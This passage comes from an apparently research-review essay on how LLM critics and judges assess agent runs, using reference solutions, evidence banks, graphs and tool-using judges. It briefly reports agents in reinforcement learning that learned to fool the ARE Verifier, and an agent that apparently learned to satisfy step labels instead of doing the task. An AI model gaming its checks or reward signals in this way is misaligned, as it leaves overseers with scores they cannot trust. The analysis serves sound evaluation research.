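*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) repeats these results and calls the weaker method an "LLM-only" baseline, but that method probably had most or all of the reference in its prompt. According to *ARE*, the prompt contained all the agent's actions and the criteria, including order constraints, timing, and exact and flexible checks. *ARE* doesn't explicitly say that the prompt also contained the oracle actions, but a check that the agent replied to the right email makes little sense without that email's identifier.

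If so, the comparison tests different ways of using a reference, not the value of having one. The prompted LLM had to count and match all the actions and check their order and timing in one go. In the ARE Verifier, a program does most of this, and the LLM answers only narrow questions, such as whether two messages are equivalent.

The three figures also show how each method went wrong. Let A be agreement, P precision, R recall and s the share of runs that really succeeded. A method rejects a share s(1 − R) of all runs wrongly and accepts a share sR(1 − P)/P wrongly. These two shares must add up to 1 − A, so

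s = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For the prompted LLM, this gives s ≈ 0.31, or about 140 successful runs and 310 failed ones.

| Method | Failed runs accepted (of about 310) | Successful runs rejected (of about 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLM | about 100 | about 24 |
| ARE Verifier | 1 or 2 | about 7 |

The prompted LLM mostly erred by accepting bad runs, the opposite of the error *ExComm* warns about. But it also rejected about one in six successful runs, while the verifier rejected about one in twenty. Better use of the same criteria seems to have reduced both kinds of mistakes.

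These results don't show how well the verifier works when agents learn to exploit it. In reinforcement learning experiments, where an agent practises tasks and learns from scores, some agents found ways to fool it, so the researchers added an LLM check on whether the agent's messages made sense overall.

The people who wrote Gaia2 tasks could also write a step-by-step solution in ordinary language, which is closer to the reference solution in *ExComm*. These solutions help reviewers check the tasks and can guide agents during training, but *ARE* does not test whether they help a critic.

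### Looking for the essential steps

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a judge a worked solution. The system, built at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, trains agents on tasks it generates itself, so it has no human answer key and has to make its own.

It does this by exploring first and writing the task afterwards. One model tries out the tools in an environment, and another turns the resulting record into a task. A model then condenses the same record into a list of actions and their results, and extracts the solution from it. The system then runs the solution in the environment and discards the task if the solution fails. The reference is therefore based on real tool outputs, but a solution that runs without errors could still answer the task poorly.

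The judge checks whether the agent's run contains each essential step of the reference, or a functional equivalent of that step. On the bridge question, an agent that found the opening date in an encyclopedia instead of on the local history page would pass this check. The judge has to decide what counts as equivalent, which the ARE Verifier avoids for lookups by ignoring them.

Correct runs get a high score and incorrect ones a low score, adjusted for things like efficiency and intermediate errors. But a run with irrelevant, invented or redundant steps gets zero unless those steps are clearly justified. A single false report of such a step could therefore reduce a good run's score to zero.

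Zhai and colleagues trained agents with three versions of the judge. With a judge that had neither the scoring rules nor the reference solution, the agents barely improved. Adding the scoring rules helped significantly. Adding the reference solution helped substantially more and brought the agents' performance close to that of agents trained on human-written tasks.

This comes closest to testing a full reference on agent runs, but it measures the agents' scores after training, not the judge's accuracy. The reference may have led the judge to reject fewer good runs, accept fewer bad ones, or rank runs more finely within each group. Any of these could improve training, but only the first would support *ExComm*'s concern about false findings.

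Zhai and colleagues also use a critic that labels each step of a run good or bad. It receives the task, the agent's actions, what the tools returned and the overall score, but no reference solution. In a successful run, a step is good if it contributed to the solution. In a failed run, it is good only if it corrected or reduced an error.

By design, the second rule labels some correct steps as bad. In the failed bridge run, the agent correctly found 1931 before it misread the census table, but the rule labels that first step as bad because it corrected nothing. The labels are meant to guide training, not to diagnose failures, and anyone who reused them as error findings would count many correct steps as errors.

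The step labels did help at low weights. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across everyday apps, an agent trained only on overall scores reached about 55%. Adding the step labels at a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 raised this to about 59%. At 0.3, the agent learned faster at first but ended at 43%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to satisfy the labels instead of doing the task. Mislabelled steps could be part of the reason, but the team didn't compare the labels with human ones.

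### Checking a run against a record of the world

A worked solution contains only the facts it uses to reach its answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had access to much more in *LiveGeo*, because their agents plan trips and meetings in a simulation of six real cities. The simulation stores the state of every place, road and event over time. It also logs each tool call, its result, and which state of the world the agent was querying.

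Each task also has a reference solution. In one example, a group needs a restaurant that serves vegetarian food, has a free table at the right time and is at most 20 minutes away for everyone. Restaurant A meets these conditions at the start. In the version where the world changes, A becomes unavailable and Restaurant B extends its hours, so the agent has to reconsider its choice.

Suppose an agent books A anyway. A critic with only the updated solution could see that the choice is wrong, but not whether the agent misread a search result, invented one, or read a correct result that later went out of date. A critic that also has the logs can tell these cases apart. If the agent checked A only before the change, the lookup was correct and the mistake was not checking again.

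The state of the world also helps if the agent chooses a restaurant that the reference solution doesn't mention. A critic could look up that restaurant's menu and opening hours and judge the choice on its merits. A reference solution alone would show only that the agent chose something else.

Zhou and colleagues used LLMs in two stages to explain failed runs. A model first proposes possible causes, then a separate review assesses them using the trace and the state of the world. This is less specific than failure attribution on Who&When because it identifies a type of failure, not a step.

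In the unchanging version of the world, the most common type of failure was "evidence hallucination", at 37.3%. A critic with incomplete logs could easily make this diagnosis by mistake, but these logs include what the tools returned, so the reviewing model could check the diagnosis against them.

When the world changed during the task, the main cause of 79.4% of failures was that agents didn't notice relevant changes. A separate analysis of the logs supports this, finding that agents saw all the changes they needed in only 14.1% of runs, and in 11.8% when irrelevant changes were mixed in. But each failed run is assigned only one main cause, so an early lapse can hide a later one. In more than a third of the runs where the agent saw every necessary change, it reported the changes correctly but still made a wrong decision.

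Zhou and colleagues don't say in their main text whether the models also saw the reference solution, and they report no comparison with the reference or the logs removed. Their figures therefore show what a critic can investigate when it has both, but not how much each adds to the critic's accuracy.

### Judges of single answers

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports, for single answers, the comparison that is missing for agents. A judge picks the better of two responses to an instruction, and its accuracy is how often its choices match those of human annotators. The judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

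The main tests used 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges on five datasets. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of them, wrote the references. Shi and colleagues compared their prompts with prompts from two earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF.

| Prompt | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

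The earlier prompts add the reference with little guidance on how to use it. The prompt that reached 79.1% tells the judge to check facts and numbers against the reference, compare how closely each response matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. With the same references, this prompt scored about five points higher than the LLMBar prompt. The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points is over the LLMBar prompt without a reference, so it reflects both the reference and the better prompt.

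Judges have graded against references since at least 2023, when the judge for MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, solved mathematics questions itself and then compared other models' answers with its own solutions. Shi and colleagues also tried having judges write their own references for general instructions. Accuracy averaged 73.3%, slightly below the 74.0% for a similar prompt with GPT-4o's references.

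The average gain hides large differences between judges. The next table uses Shi and colleagues' own prompts throughout.

| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o, with its own reference | 86.8% | 87.6% |

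With the reference, Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse, and the gain for Llama-3.1-70B was too small to be significant. These results don't support Shi and colleagues' claim that the reference significantly improved all 11 open models they tested.

A judge that already does well seems to need a better reference than its own. On the hardest dataset, which includes responses chosen to fool judges, GPT-4o scored 85.4% without a reference and 86.8% with one it wrote itself. After people corrected some of those references, it scored 88.4%. GPT-4.1 improved by similar amounts. Both models are old, and current ones might gain less.

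The prompt's wording also matters for strong judges. A second prompt told the judge to pick the response most similar to the reference. With this prompt, the 11 open models scored 77.7%, nearly as high as with the best prompt. GPT-4o scored 84.6%, which is lower than its score with no reference. This is probably because a strong judge can recognise a good response that differs from the reference, but the prompt tells it to choose by similarity instead.

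Shi and colleagues also trained two small models on the models' judgments of their own responses. Models trained with reference-guided judging scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher on two chat benchmarks than those trained with reference-free judging. For single answers, then, the reference improved both judge accuracy and training results, which makes it a little more plausible that the reference in *AgentEvolver* also made the judge more accurate.

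### From single answers to traces

Instructions for using a reference probably help critics of agents, as they did critics of single answers. The ARE Verifier results also suggest this, because splitting the comparison into small checks worked much better than putting all the criteria in one prompt. A critic given a reference solution without such instructions may gain little from it.

The small gains that strong judges get from references on single answers may not carry over to agent runs. A judge of a single answer sees everything the human annotators saw, so a more capable judge needs less help from a reference. If a search result is missing from an agent's trace, even a very strong critic can't recover it through capability alone, so a reference solution with the right value could still help.

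The accuracy figures also don't measure false error findings. A judge choosing between two responses can imagine faults in both and still choose correctly. Shi and colleagues ran a smaller test, closer to a critic's task, in which the judge rated one response at a time from 1 to 5. With a reference, the open models' accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. But this test used the ratings only to infer which response the judge preferred, so a judge that rated every response too harshly would not lose accuracy.

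Some advice that worked for single answers could be harmful for traces. The best prompt for single answers discourages material that goes beyond the reference, which makes sense when people want short replies. But agents often open extra pages, check a fact twice or take a detour, and a critic with the same instruction might wrongly report those steps as errors because they aren't in the reference.

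An answer can also have several correct routes, so a critic might do better with several references. Shi and colleagues tested this on four of the datasets, using references from different models. Judging each pair once per reference and taking a majority vote gave 78.9%, compared with 78.2% for a single reference. Putting three references in one prompt and asking for the best match to any of them gave 74.8%.

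A majority vote could be the wrong rule for traces. If an agent follows the second of three valid routes, a critic given the first or third as a reference may object to its steps, and those objections would win the vote two to one. A step should pass if any valid solution supports it, which is closer to the rule that did worse in these tests. That result may not apply to agents, though, because the references in the tests were different responses to an open-ended instruction, not different routes to the same fact.

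## When the reference misleads the critic

A reference solution records one way to reach the answer that was correct when someone wrote it. An agent can therefore be right even when it contradicts the reference, and it can match the reference without having done the work properly.

### A valid route the reference leaves out

Suppose an agent working on the bridge question finds an article saying that the town passed 50,000 inhabitants 33 years after the bridge opened. The agent answers 33 without looking up 1931 or 1964, the two dates in the reference solution. A critic that treats the reference as a list of required steps would report both lookups as missing, although nothing the agent wrote is false.

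*ExComm* offers some protection because its definition of a factual error doesn't include departures from the reference. The critic can also subtract one reference date from the other to confirm the article's figure. But the agent might instead read that the town's population passed 50,000 in the year its hospital opened, and then look up the hospital. The date it finds, 1964, matches the reference, but the reference contains nothing about a hospital, so the critic can't check that claim any better than it could without a reference.

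In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue against reference traces in general. They note that GTA, a benchmark for tool-using agents, provides one correct trace per request even though others exist. Comparing an agent's trace with that one penalises valid alternatives, and writing down every valid trace would be too much work. To test TRACE, their reference-free method, they expanded each GTA trace into several valid ones, taking into account which tool calls depend on which.

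The cost argument is strongest against references that list actions in order. An agent can do six independent lookups in 6! = 720 different orders and find the same six values each time. A reference that lists the values therefore covers many more routes than one that lists the actions, though it still doesn't cover the hospital case.

A reference can be a poor fit for a task with many correct responses, as a test on single answers shows. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares 14 small models built to make quick decisions. On JudgeBench, 11 of them reached 90–93% accuracy with a reference answer, about as accurate as much larger judges. On a set of instructions with precise constraints, one of the models, Kev-4B, scored 28% when it graded against a reference and 93% when it chose between responses. The two formats differ in more than the reference, so the reference may not explain the whole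 gap.

The usual reply is to tell the critic to accept equivalent steps, as the judge in *AgentEvolver* does. This should stop the critic from reporting a step merely because it is absent from the reference, but it doesn't provide evidence for that step. Let c be the share of correct steps that the reference covers, f₁ the rate of false findings on those steps and f₀ the rate on the others. The overall rate is

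f = c·f₁ + (1 − c)·f₀

Suppose, for illustration, that a critic invents errors in 2% of the steps its reference covers and 20% of the steps it doesn't. The overall rate is then 5.6% when the reference covers 80% of the steps, and 14.6% when it covers 30%. If the critic treats a step's absence from the reference as a sign of error, it would invent errors in uncovered steps even more often than a critic with no reference. Letting the critic label those steps "unverified" would be safer.

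### A wrong or outdated reference

Suppose the census office has since corrected its table, which now gives 1962 instead of 1964. An agent reads the table correctly and answers 31. The benchmark still expects 33, so the run counts as a failure, and the critic reports an error in step 2 because 1962 doesn't match the reference. The finding is false, and the rule that every failed run must contain an error makes this mistake harder for the critic to avoid.

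The *GAIA-Verified* audit found errors like this in GAIA. But a reference solution can also contain incorrect steps even when its final answer is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

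They also measured how a wrong reference affects a judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and experts graded models' responses to these and to the corrected MT-Bench questions. Five models then judged the responses with different kinds of reference. People made the wrong references by editing correct ones to reach a different answer in the same style. The table covers the questions that GPT-4o could answer itself.

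| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with experts (κ) |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| Belonging to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference did no harm overall, but a plausible wrong one was much worse than no reference, mainly because it made judges reject correct responses. Judges occasionally noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it, but when they accepted a response that disagreed with a wrong reference, it was usually because of faulty reasoning, such as claiming that the two agreed.

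A critic's own attempt at the task can be a faulty reference too. When GPT-4o chose between two responses to questions it could not answer, its agreement with experts was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with a human-written reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same problem, in which a judge that is confident in its own wrong answer penalises responses that may be correct. Asking a critic to write its own solution to a web question it can't answer is therefore risky.

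Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify the references. People don't necessarily have to write them, since verified GPT-4o references did nearly as well as human-written ones. Verifying a reference solution takes more work than verifying an answer, because every intermediate value matters. If each of eight values independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole solution is right only about 85% of the time.

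Redoing the arithmetic catches some of these errors easily. If a reference solution gives 1930 as the bridge's opening date but 33 as the answer, redoing the subtraction exposes the mistake. If the date is outdated and the answer was calculated from it, the subtraction would still be correct. To catch that error, a reviewer would need to check whether the source page had changed, so the reference would have to list the page each value came from and when the solution's author read it.

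### Matching in place of checking

A critic may also rely on the reference so heavily that it stops checking anything else. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in judges that assess the values an agent passes to a tool, such as the vehicle ID in a car rental.

Their first result supports *ExComm*'s warning about missing context more directly than the studies that hid whole parts of a trace. They gave seven judges only the last few steps of each history and cut every tool output to 1,000 characters. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the judges accepted correct values whose source was no longer in view 56 to 81 points less often than correct values they could still see. Restoring the full history for three of the judges narrowed this gap by 38 to 63 points. (Each judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of all correct values.)

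Ma and colleagues then had a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value, without seeing the agent's proposed value. Adding this reference to the shortened input improved all four judges in the main experiments. For the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, the chance of scoring a random correct value above a random wrong one rose from 79% to 95% on ComplexFuncBench.

To test how much the judges relied on the reference, the researchers replaced its correct value with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On the two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. They even reversed verdicts they had got right without a reference. On a third benchmark, where a program had generated the wrong values, the judges accepted wrong values at most 20 points more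 often.

Sometimes a wrong value only had to appear in the supporting text for a judge to accept it. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that were out of view and added passages from the history that happened to contain them. Three of the judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of these values. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two, although it did follow the altered references.

*Judging Against the Reference* seems to show the opposite, because its judges often ignored a false reference. It tested 13 judges on general-knowledge questions and counted a verdict as correct if it followed the supplied reference, whether true or false. With random wrong answers as the references for science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. GPT-5 did well by this standard, but it would therefore usually follow a faulty answer key.

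The two results are compatible if judges rely on a reference most when they have no strong prior belief. A model has prior beliefs about basic science but not about a particular vehicle ID. Judges in *Judging Against the Reference* also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly. A critic of web agents probably has no strong belief about the opening date of an obscure bridge, so it would tend to follow the reference, which helps only if the reference is right.

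A more direct instruction to use the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on one dataset from 37 to 23 points. Asking it to reason step by step helped on all four datasets when the false reference was plausible, but hurt on three of them when it was random. A stronger instruction to follow the reference would also make a critic more vulnerable to errors in it.

These experiments concern single values and final answers, but matching can also hide a bad step in a trace. Suppose the agent's search for the bridge fails, so the agent guesses 1931. The value matches the reference, so the critic passes the step. If a result has m equally likely values, a blind guess matches with probability 1/m. A match is unlikely for a year but happens half the time for a yes-or-no question. TRACE would count the guess as a hallucination, because its definition includes correct knowledge that no tool output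 supports. The definition in *ExComm* is less clear, since a result that the agent "derives incorrectly" could include a correct guess.

The reference can also lead a critic to judge a step by facts the agent didn't have yet. For instance, an agent might open an encyclopedia article that gives 1929, write that down as provisional, and correct it to 1931 after finding the local history page. Because the reference gives 1931, the critic may report the first note as an error even though the agent reported its source accurately. *ExComm* could then count the note as a corrected error, which would raise the recovery rate.

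A critic could avoid both problems by checking separately, for each step, whether the value agrees with the reference and whether what the agent had seen by then supported it. The reference only helps the critic judge whether the value is right. Without the tool outputs, the critic often can't tell whether the value was supported.

### More than one defensible culprit

Even with a complete trace and correct facts, experts can disagree about which steps caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) collected 289 runs of Magentic-One and Captain-Agent on GAIA and AssistantBench. Three experts independently labelled every step of every run, explained each failure they found and described what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

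Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8% and only one flagged 56.1%. From these shares, the chance that a second expert also flagged a step that the first had flagged is

(6 × 0.162 + 2 × 0.278) / [2 × (3 × 0.162 + 2 × 0.278 + 0.561)] ≈ 48%

If a benchmark used only one expert's labels, it would count about half of a critic's findings as false even if the critic agreed with that expert as much as another expert does.

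Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. In the paper's example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first and blames the step where they started writing code. Another thinks starting with code was acceptable and blames a different step. A reference solution that began with a web search would make critics side with the first analyst. The critics would then agree with each other more often, but the second analyst could still be right.

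In and colleagues suggest ranking the steps instead of blaming just one. They run a critic several times, count how often it flags each step, and compare that order with the experts' order. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the critic puts the most widely flagged steps first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the Captain-Agent runs and 0.44 on the longer Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random order. Combining one run from each of three models worked better than running any single model three times.

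The conclusion that critics looked bad on earlier benchmarks because of the scoring, not because the models lacked ability, goes further than the evidence supports. A ranking earns partial credit where naming one exact step earns none, so the scores aren't comparable, and 0.44 still leaves a lot of room for improvement. Scoring each expert against the other two would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the critics.

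Some failures have no decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed customer-service runs, they could confirm a step that made the goal unreachable in nearly 40% of the airline failures but only about 2% of the retail ones. In most of the other failures, the agent had stopped while it could still have succeeded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes "diffuse causation", where many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and only the agents as a group can be held responsible. Better records would not reveal a single agent or action to blame in such a case.

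*ExComm* avoids part of this problem by asking for all factual errors instead of one culprit. Experts are less likely to disagree about whether the agent wrote 1946 when the table gave 1964 than about whether a second agent should have checked it. But the critic must still decide whether an error affected the agent's decisions, and experts could also disagree about that.

### Only solved tasks have a reference solution

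A reference solution exists only if someone has already solved the task. Benchmark tasks normally have one, and developers can also use one to debug an agent on a task they know well. But someone who gives an agent a new question usually does so because they don't know the answer. Writing a solution just to check the agent would defeat the purpose, and it takes time. The professionals who worked with Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write and verify each question and its solution.

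A critic may also need a reference most on new tasks. When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, its agreement with experts was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't. A human-written reference raised the 0.16 to 0.81. A critic's accuracy on a benchmark with reference solutions is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on hard new tasks without them.

Zhai and colleagues write their tasks after exploring, so they have reference solutions even for tasks that the agent can't yet solve. But these tasks only approximate what users will ask for, so a user's actual request still has no reference solution.

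In *Judges Follow the Reference*, a model writes the references from the agent's own history, so they don't require a solved task. However, they do depend on that history containing the right information. If the agent opened the wrong page, a reference based on that page could repeat the error.

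## Giving the critic the evidence without a reference

If nobody has solved a task, the critic needs another way to confirm that a step is correct. Developers can save what the agent's tools returned, rearrange the log so that the critic can find the relevant parts, or give the critic tools of its own. They can also let the critic leave a step undecided.

### Saving what the tools returned

TRACE, the reference-free method from Kim and colleagues, keeps an "evidence bank" of the agent's tool calls. Step t adds the entry

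eₜ = (tool, input, output)

and the bank Eₜ contains the entries from all steps up to t. The agent's own thoughts stay out of the bank, so a claim can't later serve as evidence for itself. The check works as follows:

1. Before step t's tool call, the agent writes a thought. A language model receives the question, the thought and the bank as it stood after the previous step, Eₜ₋₁.
2. The model decides whether the bank supports the thought. Plans and reasonable inferences pass. A specific, checkable fact that is missing from the bank or contradicts it counts as a hallucination.
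3. The agent calls the tool, and the new entry joins the bank.

In the bridge example, the bank would contain the history page that gives 1931, so a critic wouldn't have to rely on the 1929 date it remembers. The bank would also contain the census table, which would contradict the misreading of 1964 as 1946. The bank works whichever valid route the agent takes, which is why Kim and colleagues prefer it to a reference trace.

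The test of TRACE used 761 runs built from GTA. In 251 of these, GPT-4o had inserted a thought that misreports a tool output, such as naming the wrong beer when the tool had read the brand correctly. The comparison judge read the full log, including tool outputs, but had no evidence bank. The table shows how often each method correctly labelled a step as hallucinated or not.

| Evaluating model | Full log | Evidence bank |
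|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| o3-mini | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6% | 93.8% |

Both methods had the tool outputs, so the gains come from arranging the evidence, not from restoring it. The percentages also look better than they are, because most steps contain no hallucination. If each of the 251 runs has one bad step and every run has n steps, a judge that never flags anything scores

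1 − (251/761)/n

which is 89.0% for three steps and 93.4% for five. Three of the judges with the full log were therefore no better than this, or only slightly better. The evidence bank raised all three above 93.4%, which suggests that it removed many false findings, but the paper doesn't report false findings and missed errors separately.

Evaluators disagree more on real runs than on planted errors. When Kim and colleagues used TRACE on runs by an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged about 32% of the steps as hallucinated and Llama-3.3-70B flagged about 5%. Both evaluators had the same evidence on these runs, and their accuracy on the planted errors was almost the same.

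The GAIA test ran TRACE on Magentic-One. Each agent had its own bank, and the orchestrator was checked against all the banks together. Magentic-One answered 20.45% of the questions correctly. Judging by their scores, the four evaluating models flagged between 15% and 20% of the steps. Nobody labelled these runs by hand, so the test shows that TRACE can run on a multi-agent system but not how accurate it is there. Some of the flagged statements may be true, because TRACE also flags correct facts that the agent recalled from training.

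An evidence bank needs software that records the outputs while the agent is running, because nobody can rebuild it later from a log that left them out. The bank also grows with every step, and a single output as long as the geochemistry simulator's reports could be too much for the model reading it. Shortening the output would bring back the original problem of missing context.

### Turning the log into a graph

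Bakish and colleagues changed how the critic reads a log without adding anything to the log. Their method, Adaptive Influence Graphs, first has a model turn the log of a failed run into a graph. Each node covers one action, which may span several steps, and summarises what the agent received and produced. An edge links an earlier action to a later one that reused part of it in a way connected to the failure. Each edge includes a note on what the later action reused and how that went wrong.

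One of the paper's examples, from a simpler version of the graph, shows why this can help. The original question was about the price of shipping a DVD to Colombia. The first agent restated it as a request to debug an error message, "unknown language json", and the other agents accepted this. At the end, an agent declared the debugging finished, but no agent had looked up the price. An edge runs directly from the restated task to the final declaration, so a critic that starts at the end can reach the cause in one step.

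A second model checks the finished graph against the log and corrects it, for up to three rounds. The critic then picks a suspect node and works backwards along the edges. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the later node's output in the original log shows the problem described on the edge between them. With Claude Sonnet 4, the critic opened more than one step of the log in 86.5% of runs and relied on the graph alone in 1.6%.

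The table gives step-level accuracy on the Captain-Agent logs in Who&When, without the correct answer.

| What the critic reads | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped | 48.8% | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Graph with one node per group | 52.0% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Adaptive graph, explored with tools | 55.2% | 54.0% | 53.2% |

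Overall, Opus 5 got 11 more of the 125 logs right. This gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if, with the graph, the critic got no more than seven logs wrong that it had got right before. But every model improved at every stage, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Exploring the graph also seems to matter, because Opus 5 scored only 50.4% when it received the adaptive graph in a single prompt.

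The large gains for the other two models came mostly from grouping, which keeps the wording of every step. It is surprising that such a small change would more than double a model's accuracy, but the baseline may be unusually low, since *AgenTracer* reports a much higher score for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same raw logs.

Sonnet 4 benefited most on failures that began late, with its accuracy rising from 10.8% to 40.5% on those at step 5 or later. Opus 5 gained less on the Magentic-One logs, even though they are much longer, improving from 13 of 58 logs to 17. Building and checking the graph also takes more tokens than reading the log once.

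A graph can't restore a search result that is missing from the log. Without the history page, it can show that later steps relied on 1931 but not whether 1931 was right. Bakish and colleagues expect the method to do better on logs that include what each agent received. The experiment also doesn't measure false findings on correct work, since all the runs had failed.

### Letting the critic look for itself

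A critic with tools can retrieve evidence that the log left out. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without this ability on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks. The tasks involve searching the web, changing files or databases, and editing office documents. For files, databases and documents, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state of the environment for the judge to inspect. For web searches, the judge could browse the web.

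In one search task, an agent had to find films that opened on the same day in China and the United States. It answered with three films and links to its sources. The judge opened the links for *The Beekeeper*, found a release date of 12 January 2024 for both countries, and accepted the entry. Without tools, the judge would have had to rely on the agent's account or its own memory. The paper's example of a file task has a similar gap, because the printed log lists the agent's calls but not what they returned.

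Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The table shows how often each judge wrongly rejected correct work, which is more useful here than the F1 score. The judges assessed single items in the agent's answer in the search tasks and whole runs in the other tasks.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
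|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in depth | 38% | 28% | 49% | 17% |
| Search for many items | 37% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
| Files | 34% | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 26% | 29% | 11% | 6% |
| Presentations | 67% | 29% | 54% | 21% |
| Text documents | 56% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 35% | 25% | 28% | 21% |

With tools, judges rejected correct work less often in 12 of the 14 comparisons. This is good evidence that they reject correct work partly because they can't see enough, and that tools help. In most cases, they also accepted bad work less often. One exception was DeepSeek-V3.2 on in-depth searches, which accepted 36% of the wrong items with tools and 21% without, so part of its improvement there came from being more lenient.

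The results don't support some of the paper's claims. Shi and colleagues write that judges with tools consistently beat the best models without them, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini scored with them. They also report that tools help under a second agent framework, ReAct, but with ReAct, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 on searches for many items, almost ten points lower than without tools.

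Judges that had the evidence still misjudged it. In most of DeepSeek-V3.2's remaining mistakes, it had called suitable tools but misread the results or drawn the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder, but left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files, confirmed this, and worked out the stricter reading of the instruction, under which the run failed, but accepted the run anyway. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high.

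*AJ-Bench* also avoids one of the main problems for a critic of GAIA runs, which is that sources can change after the agent reads them. Shi and colleagues excluded questions whose answers change quickly, such as prices and travel details, to keep the tests repeatable. Suppose the census office corrected the year in its table from 1964 to 1962 after the bridge agent's search. A critic that repeated the search would report an error, although the agent had read its source correctly. A saved copy of the original table would prevent that mistake.

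The timing of the critic's inspection matters for the same reason. A rebuilt final state may no longer contain a file that the agent used at step 3 and deleted at step 8. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a critic a copy of the environment restored to the step under review. On AppWorld, the critic can check the simulated apps as the agent found them. It then sends the agent a critique and a corrected next action, or sends nothing if it finds no error.

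Li and colleagues measured how critiques affected the agent's score, not whether the critiques were correct. Their experiments do show that unnecessary advice is risky. They intervened at random steps of successful AppWorld runs, using this critic and three other kinds of advice. All four lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that loss may not be due to the advice, because an agent that restarts from the same step can fail by chance.

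Restoring an environment is expensive. Snapshots of a virtual machine take time and storage, and repeating the agent's actions can lead to a different result, according to Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. Their verifier therefore starts with the cheapest evidence:

1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the last screenshot.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it opens earlier screenshots.
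3. If it is still unsure, it runs commands or operates the computer itself.

If the agent's task was to buy a book, the verifier might only need to open the shop's order page. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning, so that a mistaken explanation doesn't mislead the verifier.

Even so, checking takes a lot of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 28.5 steps on average to attempt a desktop task and 17.4 to verify one. It succeeded at 55.9% of the tasks and judged 83.1% of runs correctly. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But comparing the two percentages overstates the verifier's advantage, because a verifier can often guess correctly whether a run succeeded, while guessing almost never completes a desktop task.

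Tool-based checks can also introduce errors. In *ExComm*, the component that settles contradictions between agents can decide wrongly, as the paper acknowledges. For example, it could confuse miles with kilometres and "correct" a valid calculation. The agents therefore add the correction to their notes and keep the original claim. If they overwrote the claim, several agents could end up with the same wrong value, and the component would be less likely to notice the error later because the agents would no longer disagree.

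Chen and colleagues reran the agents on TraceElephant to test what a change at one step would have done, but this raised step-level accuracy by only three points.

### Leaving a step undecided

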